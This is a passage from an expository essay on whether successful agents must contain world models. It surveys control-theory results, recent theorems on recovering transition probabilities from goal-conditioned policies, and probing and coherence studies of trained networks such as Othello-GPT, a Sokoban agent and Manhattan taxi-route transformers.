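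This is a better reason to speak of a model, but it doesn't show that the regulator has a world model in the sense of transition probabilities. The mouse's memory is about what is in the box, and a fixed link from each smell to a memory would be enough to produce it. The argument also depends on the requirement to store as little as possible, because a mouse with plenty of memory could store the raw smell and work out what it means at noon. Finally, the argument depends on a variety of later tasks, so it doesn't apply to an agent that does only one.

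### The internal model principle

Control theory has a stronger result about single tasks, called the *internal model principle*. In 1976, Francis and Wonham showed for linear systems that a controller can cancel a disturbance completely, and keep doing so when the controlled system changes slightly, only if it contains a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance.

A constant disturbance is the simplest case. Recall the agent that had to bring a position x to zero. Let b be the true strength of its commands, and add a steady push d:

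x′ = x + bu + d

Suppose an engineer knows that the push is 9 and believes that b is 1. She programs the command u = −x − 9, which brings x to zero in one step. If the motor weakens and b falls to 0.9, this command gives x′ = 0.1x + 0.9, and the position settles at 1 instead of 0.

Another controller knows nothing about the push. Like the cruise control on the hill, it uses a running total z of past errors, kept by an *integrator*:

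z′ = z + ½x

u = −x − z

The total stops changing only when x is zero, so if this system settles, it settles on the target. The total ends at 10 when b = 0.9 and at 9 when b = 1, and in both cases it supplies the 9 units needed to cancel the push. The system settles for any motor strength above zero and up to about 2.6, and the engineer never has to measure that strength.

The integrator contains a copy of the disturbance's dynamics. A constant push stays the same from one step to the next (d′ = d), and so does the integrator's total once the error is zero (z′ = z). The copy is necessary because the controller must keep producing the cancelling command even when the error is zero.

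The copy also has to be of the right kind. Suppose the push grows by 0.9 at every step, with b still at 0.9. To keep up, the total has to grow by 1 at every step, which it does only if x stays at 2. Removing this error takes a second integrator that adds up the first one's totals. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls at a fixed frequency, a controller needs an oscillator with the same frequency, though it doesn't need the disturbance's amplitude in advance.

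Such a copy is a very limited model, since it describes how the push changes over time but not how strong the motor is. A controller that is allowed to miss the target by 1 doesn't need even this model, because the engineer's first design would be good enough.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examine the assumptions behind a more general version of the principle. The controller has to reach the target from any starting point and stay there, and it then has to run without responding to its input. They note that many controllers don't meet the requirement to run without responding to input. For example, a controller that keeps a noisy system within a margin of error has to keep reacting to the noise.

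Concluding that the controller models the disturbance alone also requires assuming that each long-run state of the disturbance occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify. Without it, they can still prove that the controller models the whole system, including the controller itself, in the sense that the controller's states are a simplified version of the system's states and change in step with them.

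### Reading a controller's states as beliefs

Baltieri and colleagues also show that an observer can interpret such a model as a set of beliefs. The observer takes each state of the controller to mean that the world is in one of the states that correspond to it. For example, a total that has settled at 10 could mean a push of 9 with a motor strength of 0.9, or a push of 10 with a strength of 1. The observer can say that the controller believes one of these combinations is true, without assigning probabilities to them.

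This belief is unusual because it changes over time without using new observations. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to agents that keep responding to their senses and can't observe everything. For example, suppose a room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. A thermostat switches the heating off at 23°C and on at 20°C. Its task is to keep the room between 19°C and 25°C.

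In normal operation, the room is between 20°C and 22°C whenever the heating is on and between 21°C and 23°C whenever it is off. An observer can treat these ranges as the thermostat's beliefs. These beliefs are always true, always imply that the task is going well, and change sensibly with the evidence. If the heating is on and the sensor reads 22°C, a perfect reasoner would conclude that the temperature is exactly 22°C. The belief attributed to the thermostat is only that the temperature is between 20°C and 22°C, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget details in this way.

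They prove that such an interpretation exists for every good regulator, at least when nothing in the system is random. If an agent and its environment can stay within acceptable limits indefinitely, there is a set of joint states that they never leave. The observer interprets each agent state as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in this set. Because the system never leaves the set, the belief assigned to the agent's next state always includes the environment's actual next state. They also prove the converse, that any agent that admits such an interpretation is a good regulator.

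The theorem applies so broadly that we learn little about any particular system from it. A doorstop keeps a door open and has only one state, so an observer can attribute to it the permanent belief that the door is in the acceptable range. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and contrast it with the beliefs of a detective, which change in complicated ways as clues arrive. They stress that the beliefs belong to the observer's interpretation as much as to the agent, and that a different observer could attribute different ones. The theorem therefore can't show that a successful agent uses a model to choose its actions.

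### Catching a ball without predicting its path

A fielder can catch a fly ball without predicting where it will come down, by following a *gaze rule*. She watches the ball and runs so that the tangent of her angle of gaze rises at a constant rate. This tangent is the ball's height above her eyes divided by its horizontal distance from her.

Suppose a batter hits a ball upwards at 20 metres per second and forwards at 15. If we ignore air resistance and the fielder's height, and round gravity to 10 metres per second squared, the ball lands 60 metres from the batter after 4 seconds. The fielder starts 72 metres from the batter.

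| Time | Tangent if she stands still | Tangent if she runs in at 3 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 2 seconds | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| 3 seconds | 0.56 | 0.83 |

If she stands still, the tangent rises more and more slowly, a sign that the ball will land in front of her. If she runs in at 3 metres per second, the tangent rises steadily, and she reaches the 60-metre mark just as the ball does. She never has to work out where or when it will land.

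The rule doesn't depend on this particular path. As the ball comes down, its height approaches zero, so the tangent can keep rising only if the distance approaches zero too. A fielder who manages to follow the rule to the end will therefore be under the ball, even if wind has pushed it off course. She does need to know that running forwards makes the tangent rise faster and running backwards slows its rise.

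Someone who believes that skill depends on models can reply that the gaze rule is an optimal policy. Suppose a planner with a perfect model of the ball's flight wants to reach the landing point on time with the least effort, measured by the square of running speed added up over the run. The best plan is to run at a constant speed, which is what the gaze rule produces when there is no air resistance. On this view, the rule is the result of a model-based calculation that has already been done.

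The reply explains why the rule works so well, but it doesn't show that the fielder has a model. The planner needs to know the ball's speed and the strength of gravity to find the best run, while the fielder can follow the rule without knowing either. Evolution or practice could have given her the rule without her ever doing the planner's calculation. But without a model, she can't answer other questions about the ball. For example, knowing where it was going to land would help her if she had to decide at once whether to leave the catch to a teammate.

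### How much an optimal policy reveals

Even if an agent has no separate model, its policy carries some information about its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. They consider an environment with n states and m actions and an agent that always sees the current state. Its policy assigns one action to each state, so there are mⁿ possible policies.

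Harwood and colleagues prove that learning the optimal policy for a known reward gives an observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the transition probabilities. The proof assumes that she initially treats all possible transition functions as equally likely, and that the reward depends only on the state and isn't the same in every state.

The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose one policy is optimal in some environment. If we swap the effects of the actions in the states where a second policy differs from it, we get an equally likely environment in which the second policy is optimal. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of environments, and ties are too rare to affect the result. Learning which policy is optimal leaves a fraction 1/mⁿ of the possible environments.

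An environment with n = 20 states and m = 5 actions has about 95 trillion possible policies, so the optimal one carries about 46 bits of information. The transition function has nm(n − 1) = 1,900 free parameters. Recording even one yes-or-no fact about each parameter would take 1,900 bits, so the policy leaves nearly everything about the environment undetermined.

The 46-bit figure holds if environments are distributed uniformly, or in any other way that relabeling the actions leaves unchanged. Real environments are rarely distributed like this. If the observer already knows that "right" moves a robot to the right and that the dock is at the right-hand end, she learns nothing from seeing it drive right. But no distribution could give her more than 46 bits, because 46 bits are enough to specify which of the 95 trillion policies the agent follows.

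Harwood and colleagues leave several cases to future work, including nearly optimal policies, policies that use memory or randomness, and agents that can't see the whole state.

Success at one task shows that an agent's policy suits the features of its environment that matter for that task, but not that the agent can predict the effects of its actions. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) makes a similar point about agents with only immediate goals, for which a constant policy can be enough. In the corridor, for example, always driving right is the best way to the dock whether tile 6 is slippery or dry, so an observer can't tell from that policy whether the tile is slippery.

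## Does success at many goals force an agent to have an accurate model?

An observer can learn little about the environment from a policy for a single task, but an agent that can pursue many goals has a separate set of choices for each one. Several theorems published since 2024 show that an observer can work out the environment's transition probabilities from these choices if the agent does well enough at a suitable set of goals, or keeps doing well when the environment changes. The implications for real agents depend heavily on which goals the theorems use.

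### Coping with changes to the environment

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) notes that the agent in this theorem knows which change has taken place.

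In the corridor, such changes can reveal what a robot has learned. The robot is on tile 5 and may go to either end. A caretaker announces that he will wet tile 6 with probability q. Going left is always worth 0.656, while going right is worth 0.729 if the tile is dry and 0.561 if it is wet. A competent robot therefore goes right when q is below about 0.43 and left when it is above. An observer who knows how the dry tiles behave can vary q, find the point where the robot switches, and calculate that the wheels grip on the wet tile with probability 1/4.

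Other changes show the direction of cause and effect. If the caretaker removes the bulb on a wet day and a robot's regret stays below 0.095, the robot can't be planning with the model in which the lamp makes the floor slippery.

Nayebi points out that Richens and Everitt assume deterministic policies and a limit on the agent's worst-case regret, not just its average regret. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the result to sequences of decisions in which actions affect the outcome through other variables.

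### Goals with several steps

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state and doesn't choose its actions at random.

The simplest goals require a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a series of these, and its *goal depth* is the number of sub-goals in the series. An agent achieves a *composite goal* by completing any one of several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot could either repair a machine, which takes a series of steps that must all work, or find an engineer and report the fault. Its best choice depends on which is more likely to succeed.

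The theorem applies to a *goal-conditioned policy*, which receives the goal as an input. If the agent's failure rate is at most δ on every composite goal up to depth n, an observer can use its policy to estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof gives the agent goals that work like bets. To find out how well the wheels grip on tile 6, an observer gives the robot this goal:

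- Drive left first, then make 25 attempts to drive right from tile 6, with the wheels gripping at most k times.
- Or drive right first, then make the same 25 attempts, with the wheels gripping more than k times.

The robot has no time limit for returning to tile 6 between attempts. Its first move commits it to one of the bets, and after that it can't improve its odds. The table shows the chance of winning each bet when the true probability of grip is 1/4.

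| k | At most k grips | More than k grips | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 6 | 0.56 | 0.44 | Left |
| 7 | 0.73 | 0.27 | Left |

The observer repeats the question for each value of k. A perfect robot switches from right to left at k = 6, which gives an estimate of 6/25, or 0.24. An imperfect robot can switch at the wrong k, but only where the two bets have similar chances of winning. A robot with a failure rate of 0.04 can choose the worse bet only if that bet's chance of winning is at least 96 per cent of the better one's. The two bets are never that close, so this robot also switches at 6. A robot with a failure rate of 0.3 might switch at 7 instead, giving an estimate of 0.28.

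Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for driving right from tile 6 and one for the result. The first move adds one more, so a goal with 25 attempts has depth 51.

### How accurate the model has to be

At depth 51 and a failure rate of 0.04, the theorem limits the error to 0.10 for a transition with probability 0.5. For a transition with probability 0.01, the limit is 0.02, twice the probability, so an agent could treat this rare event as impossible. Over 25 attempts, the event has a 78 per cent chance of never happening, so even a perfect agent would bet that it won't. Distinguishing a probability of 0.01 from zero with bets of this kind takes at least 69 attempts, which requires a depth of 139. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with limited depth or an imperfect success rate may need to learn only the more common transitions.

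The formula gives the worst-case error, which is 0.09 for the grip on tile 6. The estimate from the robot's choices was off by only 0.01. Richens and colleagues show that when δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n.

Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. With a failure rate of 0.9, the agent may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but at depth 481 the theorem gives the same bound on its model error as in the example above.

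### Why immediate goals reveal nothing

A robot on tile 6 that must reach tile 7 in one step should drive right whether its wheels grip 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove a companion theorem that even if a policy is optimal for all such immediate goals, an observer can't use it to rule out any value for any transition probability.

An agent's choice of action shows only that the action is at least as good as the alternatives. The same choice would be optimal in a world where every action had identical effects, whatever the probabilities of those effects. Deeper goals avoid this problem because they let an observer compare the results of repeated attempts.

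### New goals or a changed environment?

Coping with a changed environment requires more knowledge than succeeding at new goals, as the example of the robot with the reversed lamp showed. Richens and colleagues derive this result in general by combining their theorem with the 2024 theorem. A planner that knows the true transition function can pursue every goal as well as possible, even if it is wrong about whether the lamp influences the water or the water influences the lamp.

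The transition function still contains some causal knowledge, because it describes what happens when the agent acts. Nayebi relates this to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal knowledge. Transition probabilities are enough to answer questions about the effects of an agent's actions, which belong to the middle level, but generally not counterfactual questions, which belong to the highest.

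For example, suppose the robot's wheels spin when it tries to drive right from tile 6. In one possible world, the water makes the wheels slip in both directions at the same moments, so they would also have slipped if the robot had tried to drive left. In another, the two directions are independent, so the wheels might have gripped. If the wheels grip a quarter of the time in each direction in both worlds, the transition probabilities are identical. The robot can try only one direction at a time, so no goal of the kind used in the theorem depends on what would have happened in the other direction.

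### Random choices and hidden states

Many trained agents choose partly at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to such agents, with a looser limit on the error. For n attempts, the limit is

√[2P(1 − P)L/n] + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)]

With 25 attempts and a failure rate of 0.04, this gives 0.18 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.08 for a probability of 0.01. The failure rate must also be below 1/2. This is because a robot that tosses a coin to choose its first move wins half its bets without knowing anything about the floor, so its failure rate on these goals is at most 1/2.

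Cifuentes also shows that the result holds when the agent can't see the state, even if it has no useful sensors. A robot that drives around at random will eventually make its 25 attempts on tile 6, so it only needs to choose the right bet at the start. It can succeed without knowing that it was on tile 6, because the goal refers to the robot's real position.

This makes the result less impressive. Cifuentes acknowledges that the goals are "completely independent from the world, except for the probability" in question. If the goals referred to the robot's observations instead, a robot whose sensors always gave the same reading could be optimal without knowing anything about the corridor. The result might also fail if slow success counted for less, because driving at random takes a long time.

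Another of Cifuentes's theorems uses much simpler goals, with only two sequences each. Written out in full, each bet in the original proof lists all 33.5 million possible sequences of 25 grips and slips. In the simpler version, the robot could bet either that its wheels will grip on the first attempt, which has a chance of 0.25, or that they will slip four times in a row, which has a chance of 0.32. It should bet on the slips. Five slips in a row have a chance of only 0.24, so if the choice is between those and a grip, it should bet on the grip. From these two choices, we can infer that the true probability of a grip is between 0.245 and 0.276. For deterministic agents with a failure rate below 1/2, the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n.

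### Success on average

Real agents may do well at most goals but fail badly at a few. Nayebi therefore limits average regret across goals instead of regret on every goal, and also allows agents to make random choices.

If the better of two complementary bets wins with probability ½ + m, and the agent chooses the worse one with probability w, its regret as a fraction of the best possible success rate is

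w × 4m/(1 + 2m)

When the better bet wins 75 per cent of the time, a regret of 0.04 means the agent chooses wrongly 6 per cent of the time. When the better bet wins only 51 per cent of the time, the agent can choose wrongly every time and still have a regret below 0.04. Low regret therefore requires good choices only when one bet is clearly better.

Nayebi limits the average error in the recovered transition probabilities to

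√[(1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)]/√n + r(1 + 2γ)/(4γ)

plus a term that shrinks as 1/n. Here r is the average regret, n is the number of attempts, and γ is the margin above which we count a bet as clear. We can choose any γ between 0 and ½. With 25 attempts and an average regret of 0.04, the best choice gives a limit of about 0.36 before the extra term. More attempts reduce the limit, but never below the average regret.

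An average can also hide an important error. The corridor has 128 combinations of a starting tile, an action and a next tile. If a robot's model wrongly predicts that driving right from tile 6 always works, it is off by 0.75 on two of these combinations. This adds only 0.012 to its average error.

For agents that can't see the state, Nayebi uses goals about future observations, which avoids the problem with Cifuentes's sensorless robot. The agent bets on whether it will observe some event after a given sequence of actions. This bet shows only whether the agent treats the event as more or less likely than not, so the observer also asks it to choose between betting on the event and lotteries with known odds. With K lotteries at evenly spaced odds and an average regret of r, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2r + 1/(4K²). For example, ten lotteries and an average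 regret of 0.01 give a root-mean-square error of at most 0.15.

### What an agent has to remember

An agent that can't see everything may need to remember what it saw earlier. Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off in the morning, and the robot's wheels later grip on tile 6 with probability 1/4 if it was on and 3/4 if it was off. The robot can no longer see the lamp. If it remembers whether the lamp was on, it can win 75 per cent of its bets on the next attempt. If its memory is the same in both cases, it wins only half, a regret of 1/3.

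Nayebi proves in general that an agent cannot avoid some average regret if its memory treats two histories as the same even though they call for opposite, clear bets. The regret depends on how clear the bets are and how often such pairs arise. Wentworth had shown that a perfect regulator must remember any observation that affects its later choices, and Nayebi's theorem extends this kind of argument to imperfect agents. But the theorem only applies to differences that the goals test, so an agent can forget differences that never affect its bets.

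Yamin and colleagues study agents that have to work out for themselves which of several environments they are in. If two environments require different actions at the same place, and the agent comes close enough to the best possible performance in both, its memory must distinguish them there. "Close enough" means a regret below

½ × ρ × γᵀ × g

where ρ is the minimum chance of reaching that place at the relevant time, T is the latest such time, γ is now the discount factor, and g is the loss from a wrong action. If the agent is certain to arrive at step 10, the discount factor is 0.99 and a wrong action costs 0.5, its regret has to be below 0.23.

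They illustrated the theorem with ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork. The agent has to reach the upper or lower end, but in half the episodes the "up" and "down" actions are swapped. Agents without memory succeeded only 19 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for choosing an arm at random, because they often hesitated at the fork until time ran out. Agents that could see their last few steps succeeded 88 per cent of the time, and two kinds with recurrent memory succeeded 75 and 78 per cent of the time. A recurrent agent that received the correct answer about the swap also succeeded only 78 per cent of the time, so training difficulties may explain much of the shortfall.

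When the agents first reached the fork, a probe couldn't detect from their internal activations whether the actions were swapped. After the agents with memory had entered an arm and come back, the probe was correct at least 97 per cent of the time. This supports the general idea, but it isn't a strict test of the theorem, which defines regret relative to an agent that already knows the environment. Nothing in the corridor reveals the swap before the first choice, so even an agent with memory couldn't distinguish the two environments at that point.

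Yamin and colleagues also prove that an observer can decode approximate transition probabilities from an agent's memory. For this result, they further assume that the values of goals that test what happens at the next step can be predicted from the memory. Those values are averages over the possible next states, so this is already close to assuming that the memory contains the transition probabilities.

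### Checking one transition at a time

Richens and colleagues point out that, for any failure rate below 1, the recovered model becomes as accurate as we like if the goals are deep enough. But in *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that some agents can't stay within a fixed failure rate at every depth. If a deterministic agent's actions depend only on the current state and the goal, and the agent isn't optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, possibly a very deep one, on which it exceeds that rate.

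If an agent has 90 per cent of the best possible chance of completing a task once, and each attempt is independent, it has only 48 per cent of the best possible chance of completing it seven times in a row. This makes an unlimited increase in depth unrealistic for these agents, but it doesn't contradict the theorem by Richens and colleagues, which requires a given failure rate only up to a fixed depth.

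Lu and colleagues therefore assess each transition separately. They ask the agent to bet on either exactly r or exactly r + 1 successes in n attempts. If the wheels grip a quarter of the time, 6 grips in 25 attempts are more likely than 5 or 7, so a perfect robot switches at r = 6. This places the probability between 6/26 and 7/26, with an estimate of 0.25 in the middle. For an agent with a failure rate δ below 1/2, the error for an approved transition is at most

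1/[2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

The table compares the limits for 25 attempts and a failure rate of 0.04.

| Result | Agent | Limit when P = 0.5 | Limit when P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Deterministic | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Cifuentes | May choose at random | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Lu and colleagues | Deterministic, approved transitions only | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Some of the accuracy under the tighter limit comes from discarding transitions on which the implied model is wrong. The procedure takes the true transition probability as an input and approves a transition only if that value lies in the range that the agent's choices imply. If a robot acted as though its wheels gripped with a probability of 0.6, its choices would imply a range of 0.58 to 0.62. The procedure would reject this transition because the true value, 0.25, is outside the range. The result is therefore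 weaker evidence that competence itself forces accuracy.

Lu and colleagues reply that the true probability is only an external reference, which could come from a simulator, recorded data or targeted measurements. The step that computes the estimate doesn't use it. They want to find out where an agent is reliable, and the procedure can do that if the auditor already understands the relevant part of the environment. It can't help someone who wants to learn about an unfamiliar environment from the agent.

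They also prove that behaviour alone can mislead an observer. If an agent does badly at a set of goals, its behaviour can still look competent under some false model. An observer who assumed the agent was competent might recover that model instead of the true one.

In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at approved transitions and a pen and paper at rejected ones. The agent took nearly optimal routes to the key and door, but often got stuck in loops when it had to reach the pen and paper.

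### Are the goals just questions about probabilities?

The goals in these proofs are close to direct questions about the transition probabilities. To bet well on whether its wheels will grip more than 6 times in 25 attempts, the robot unsurprisingly needs to know how likely they are to grip. The theorem would be more relevant to ordinary competence if everyday tasks required the same knowledge.

Many tasks in the corridor don't require an accurate model. Suppose the robot has to visit tile 8, then tile 1, and so on, until it has made 50 visits. This goal has a depth of 50, but the robot is certain to achieve it eventually if it drives towards each tile and tries again whenever its wheels spin. It needs to know which way to go, but not how often the wheels grip. A deep goal therefore forces an agent to learn the probabilities only if success depends on them.

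Richens and colleagues answer that the proof needs only a small set of simple goals, and that many other sets would probably work too. The maintenance robot's choice between repairing the machine and finding an engineer is an ordinary decision that depends on probabilities. They also suggest that an animal would need a model if it had to get such choices right the first time because a mistake could kill it. This is plausible, but a single choice between two long plans usually depends on many transitions at once. They leave it to future work to find other simple tasks that would reveal the whole model.

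The bets also prevent the agent from learning before it commits. If the robot could make 100 practice runs on tile 6 before choosing, it could succeed without knowing the grip in advance, as long as it was able to learn it. Richens and colleagues accept that agents will have to learn as they go in environments they can't model beforehand. The theorem therefore limits only what an agent can do without practice.

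### Does the agent use the model?

The robot could make all the right bets by looking up the answers in a stored list. An observer could recover the transition probabilities from the list, even if the robot never used them to predict anything. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't show how the agent uses the model, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

The information does come from the policy, however, because the same recovery procedure works for every agent and environment that meets the assumptions. The theorem therefore establishes more than the good regulator theorem, under which a controller that ignores its surroundings can count as a model of them.

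The recovered model is approximately accurate because the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment. Richens and colleagues also consider an agent whose choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, but not necessarily in the real environment. The same procedure recovers that model even if it is false, so recovering a model doesn't by itself show that the model is accurate.

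### Do the results carry over to real environments?

The theorem assumes that the agent can always get from one state to another, which excludes permanent damage. It wouldn't apply to a robot whose wheels could jam for good, although a useful model should include that danger. The theorem also requires fixed transition probabilities. If the grip on tile 6 changed from week to week, there would be no single probability to recover unless the state included whatever caused the change.

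Richens and colleagues reply that they studied the simplest interesting environments, and that realistic ones are likely to demand even more of an agent. That may be true of environments that are harder to predict. But hidden states can also reduce what an agent needs to know, as Cifuentes shows with an example of goals based on uninformative observations.

They also conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents", because any agent that meets their standard must have learned a model. This removes one argument for model-free training, that it avoids the difficulty of learning how the environment works. But the theorem restricts only what a successful policy must contain, so engineers could still find that trial and error is the easiest way to produce one, even though the policy would then encode a model that nobody built into it.

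## How is a trained policy tested for a world model?

Researchers have to look for a world model indirectly because a trained network has no table of transition probabilities they can read. They can infer a model from the agent's choices, look for one in the network's activations, check whether the network's outputs are consistent with one another, or compare the network with an ideal learner. These tests measure different properties, and the same network can pass one and fail another.

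### Querying the policy

The theorem about many goals suggests a practical test in which an observer offers the agent pairs of bets and works out which transition probabilities would make its choices sensible. Richens and colleagues tried this in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents on each amount of data, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random action.

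The experiment offered a choice between a run of grips and a run of slips, much like Cifuentes's simpler bets. On tile 6 of the corridor, for example, a competent robot prefers two grips in a row (a chance of 0.063) to ten slips in a row (0.056), but prefers ten slips to three grips (0.016). Those choices imply that the probability of a grip is between 0.245 and 0.302. The procedure estimates it at 0.276, and the true value is 0.25.

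The table shows the average error of the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals can test an agent's knowledge more finely, but they can't reveal knowledge it doesn't have. For agents with 500 steps of experience, increasing the depth from 50 to 600 made almost no difference. With 10,000 steps, an agent has tried each action in each state about 100 times on average. If the true probability is 0.2, a frequency estimated from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03, so the remaining error of 0.031 probably comes from the agents' limited data rather than the bets.

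Every agent failed completely at some goals at every depth, so the theorem did not guarantee that a world model could be recovered from the agent's policy, but the recovery still worked. Richens and colleagues measured the greatest goal depth at which each agent kept its average regret to 0.04, and found that the error in the recovered model shrank roughly as one over the square root of that depth.

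However, these agents planned with an explicit model fitted to their data. The recovery procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour alone, but not that a model-free agent would have one to recover. The test also requires an agent that accepts goals in the form of bets, which most trained networks don't.

An agent that bets badly can also produce estimates, but they may be wrong. Lu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 20 states. Their procedure rejected some transitions as inconsistent with the true probabilities, and the estimates for those transitions stayed inaccurate however deep the goals were. This is partly true by construction, because the transitions were selected for that inconsistency.

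### Reading the activations

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues published the best-known study of this kind, on a network called Othello-GPT. It was a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, and it learned to predict the next move from written records of Othello games. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. The researchers trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activations. They then edited the activations to represent a disc as the opposite colour, and the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

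The edits show that the network used this information, which the probes alone could not show. But a network can keep a record of the current board without predicting what each move will do.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for predictions of the future in an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by model-free reinforcement learning, and its network runs the same computation three times before each move.

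Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes trained on the network's activations were far more accurate than probes trained on the raw board. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the probes' predictions became more accurate during the wait, which suggests that the network was improving a plan. The agent began to benefit from extra time at about the same stage of training that the probes began to work.

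The researchers then tried to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added numbers to the network's activations that, according to the probes, represented "never step here" along the short route and directed the agent towards the long one. The agent took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of levels, depending on which layer they edited, compared with 28 to 34 per cent after random edits of a similar size. When they tried to make the agent push a box the long way round, the probe-based edits succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of levels and random edits in 4 to 32 per cent.

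Richens and colleagues think this reasoning risks circularity. If researchers assume that an agent will respond sensibly to edits of its model, they are close to assuming that it has a causal model. The objection is weaker when they measure the response, as Bush and colleagues did, because the edits could have failed.

### Does the probe do the work?

A probe can succeed even if the network does not compute the property being probed for. If the corridor robot's activations contain little more than a copy of the camera image, a large enough probe could learn to recognise wet floor from that copy, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the robot's own network recognises it.

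One precaution is to keep the probe simple. The main probes for the Sokoban agent took 32 numbers per square as input and had 160 adjustable parameters. Another is to train the same probe on the raw input, as Bush and colleagues did, or on an untrained network. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed also training the probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those nearly as well as the real ones, we can infer little about the network from its success.

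The choice of labels is harder to control for. A probe can find only the features that researchers thought to label, so a failed probe may mean that the network stores the information in an unexpected form. Bush and colleagues had to guess that the agent would plan square by square.

Researchers can sometimes do without a probe. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network of the same design and could read its plan directly from individual *channels*, which are grids of activations laid out like the board. A high value on a square in a "right" channel meant that a box there would later move right. When the researchers erased what the 59 plan channels had stored from earlier steps, the rate of solved puzzles fell by 58 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 11 per cent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels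 reduced it by 41 per cent.

Taufeeque and colleagues also examined the weights that connect these channels. Some weights extend a planned path by one square in the direction of the move, forwards from a box or backwards from a target, and walls produce negative values that stop the extension. The weights therefore contain part of a transition model, because they encode how each action changes a position and where movement is impossible. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a puzzle on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Examining the weights comes closer to finding a world model than reading a plan does, because a plan could also come from a memorised list of solutions.

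### Checking for coherence

A network's outputs can each look right but be inconsistent with one another. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, despite having no information about the board.

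The main experiment used taxi routes in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links between them. The researchers trained transformers to predict the next turn from the starting point, the destination and the turns so far. Some learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and some from random drives. Nearly all the turns they predicted were legal, and a probe could usually read the taxi's current intersection from their activations.

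Vafa and colleagues then tested for two kinds of incoherence. The *compression* test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The *distinction* test uses two routes that lead to different intersections or have different destinations. Some continuations are possible after only one of these routes, and the test checks whether the network accepts them after that route and rejects them after the other. The researchers also forced the taxi off its route by replacing some of its turns with the legal turn the network rated least likely.

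| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 51% |

The first network in the table found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips, but it failed when a few detours were added. The network trained on random drives did much better, probably because its training data included taxis in many more unusual situations.

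The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by this third network's routes. That map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether a few mistakes could cause this, they added random errors at the same rate to routes from the true map. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to Manhattan.

Two versions of Othello-GPT showed a similar contrast when they were retested. The version trained on artificial games passed the coherence tests and played almost perfectly after forced moves. The version trained on championship games did badly on both, although the two versions had similar results on the older tests, which checked for legal moves and probed for the board state.

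### A good map with a lost driver

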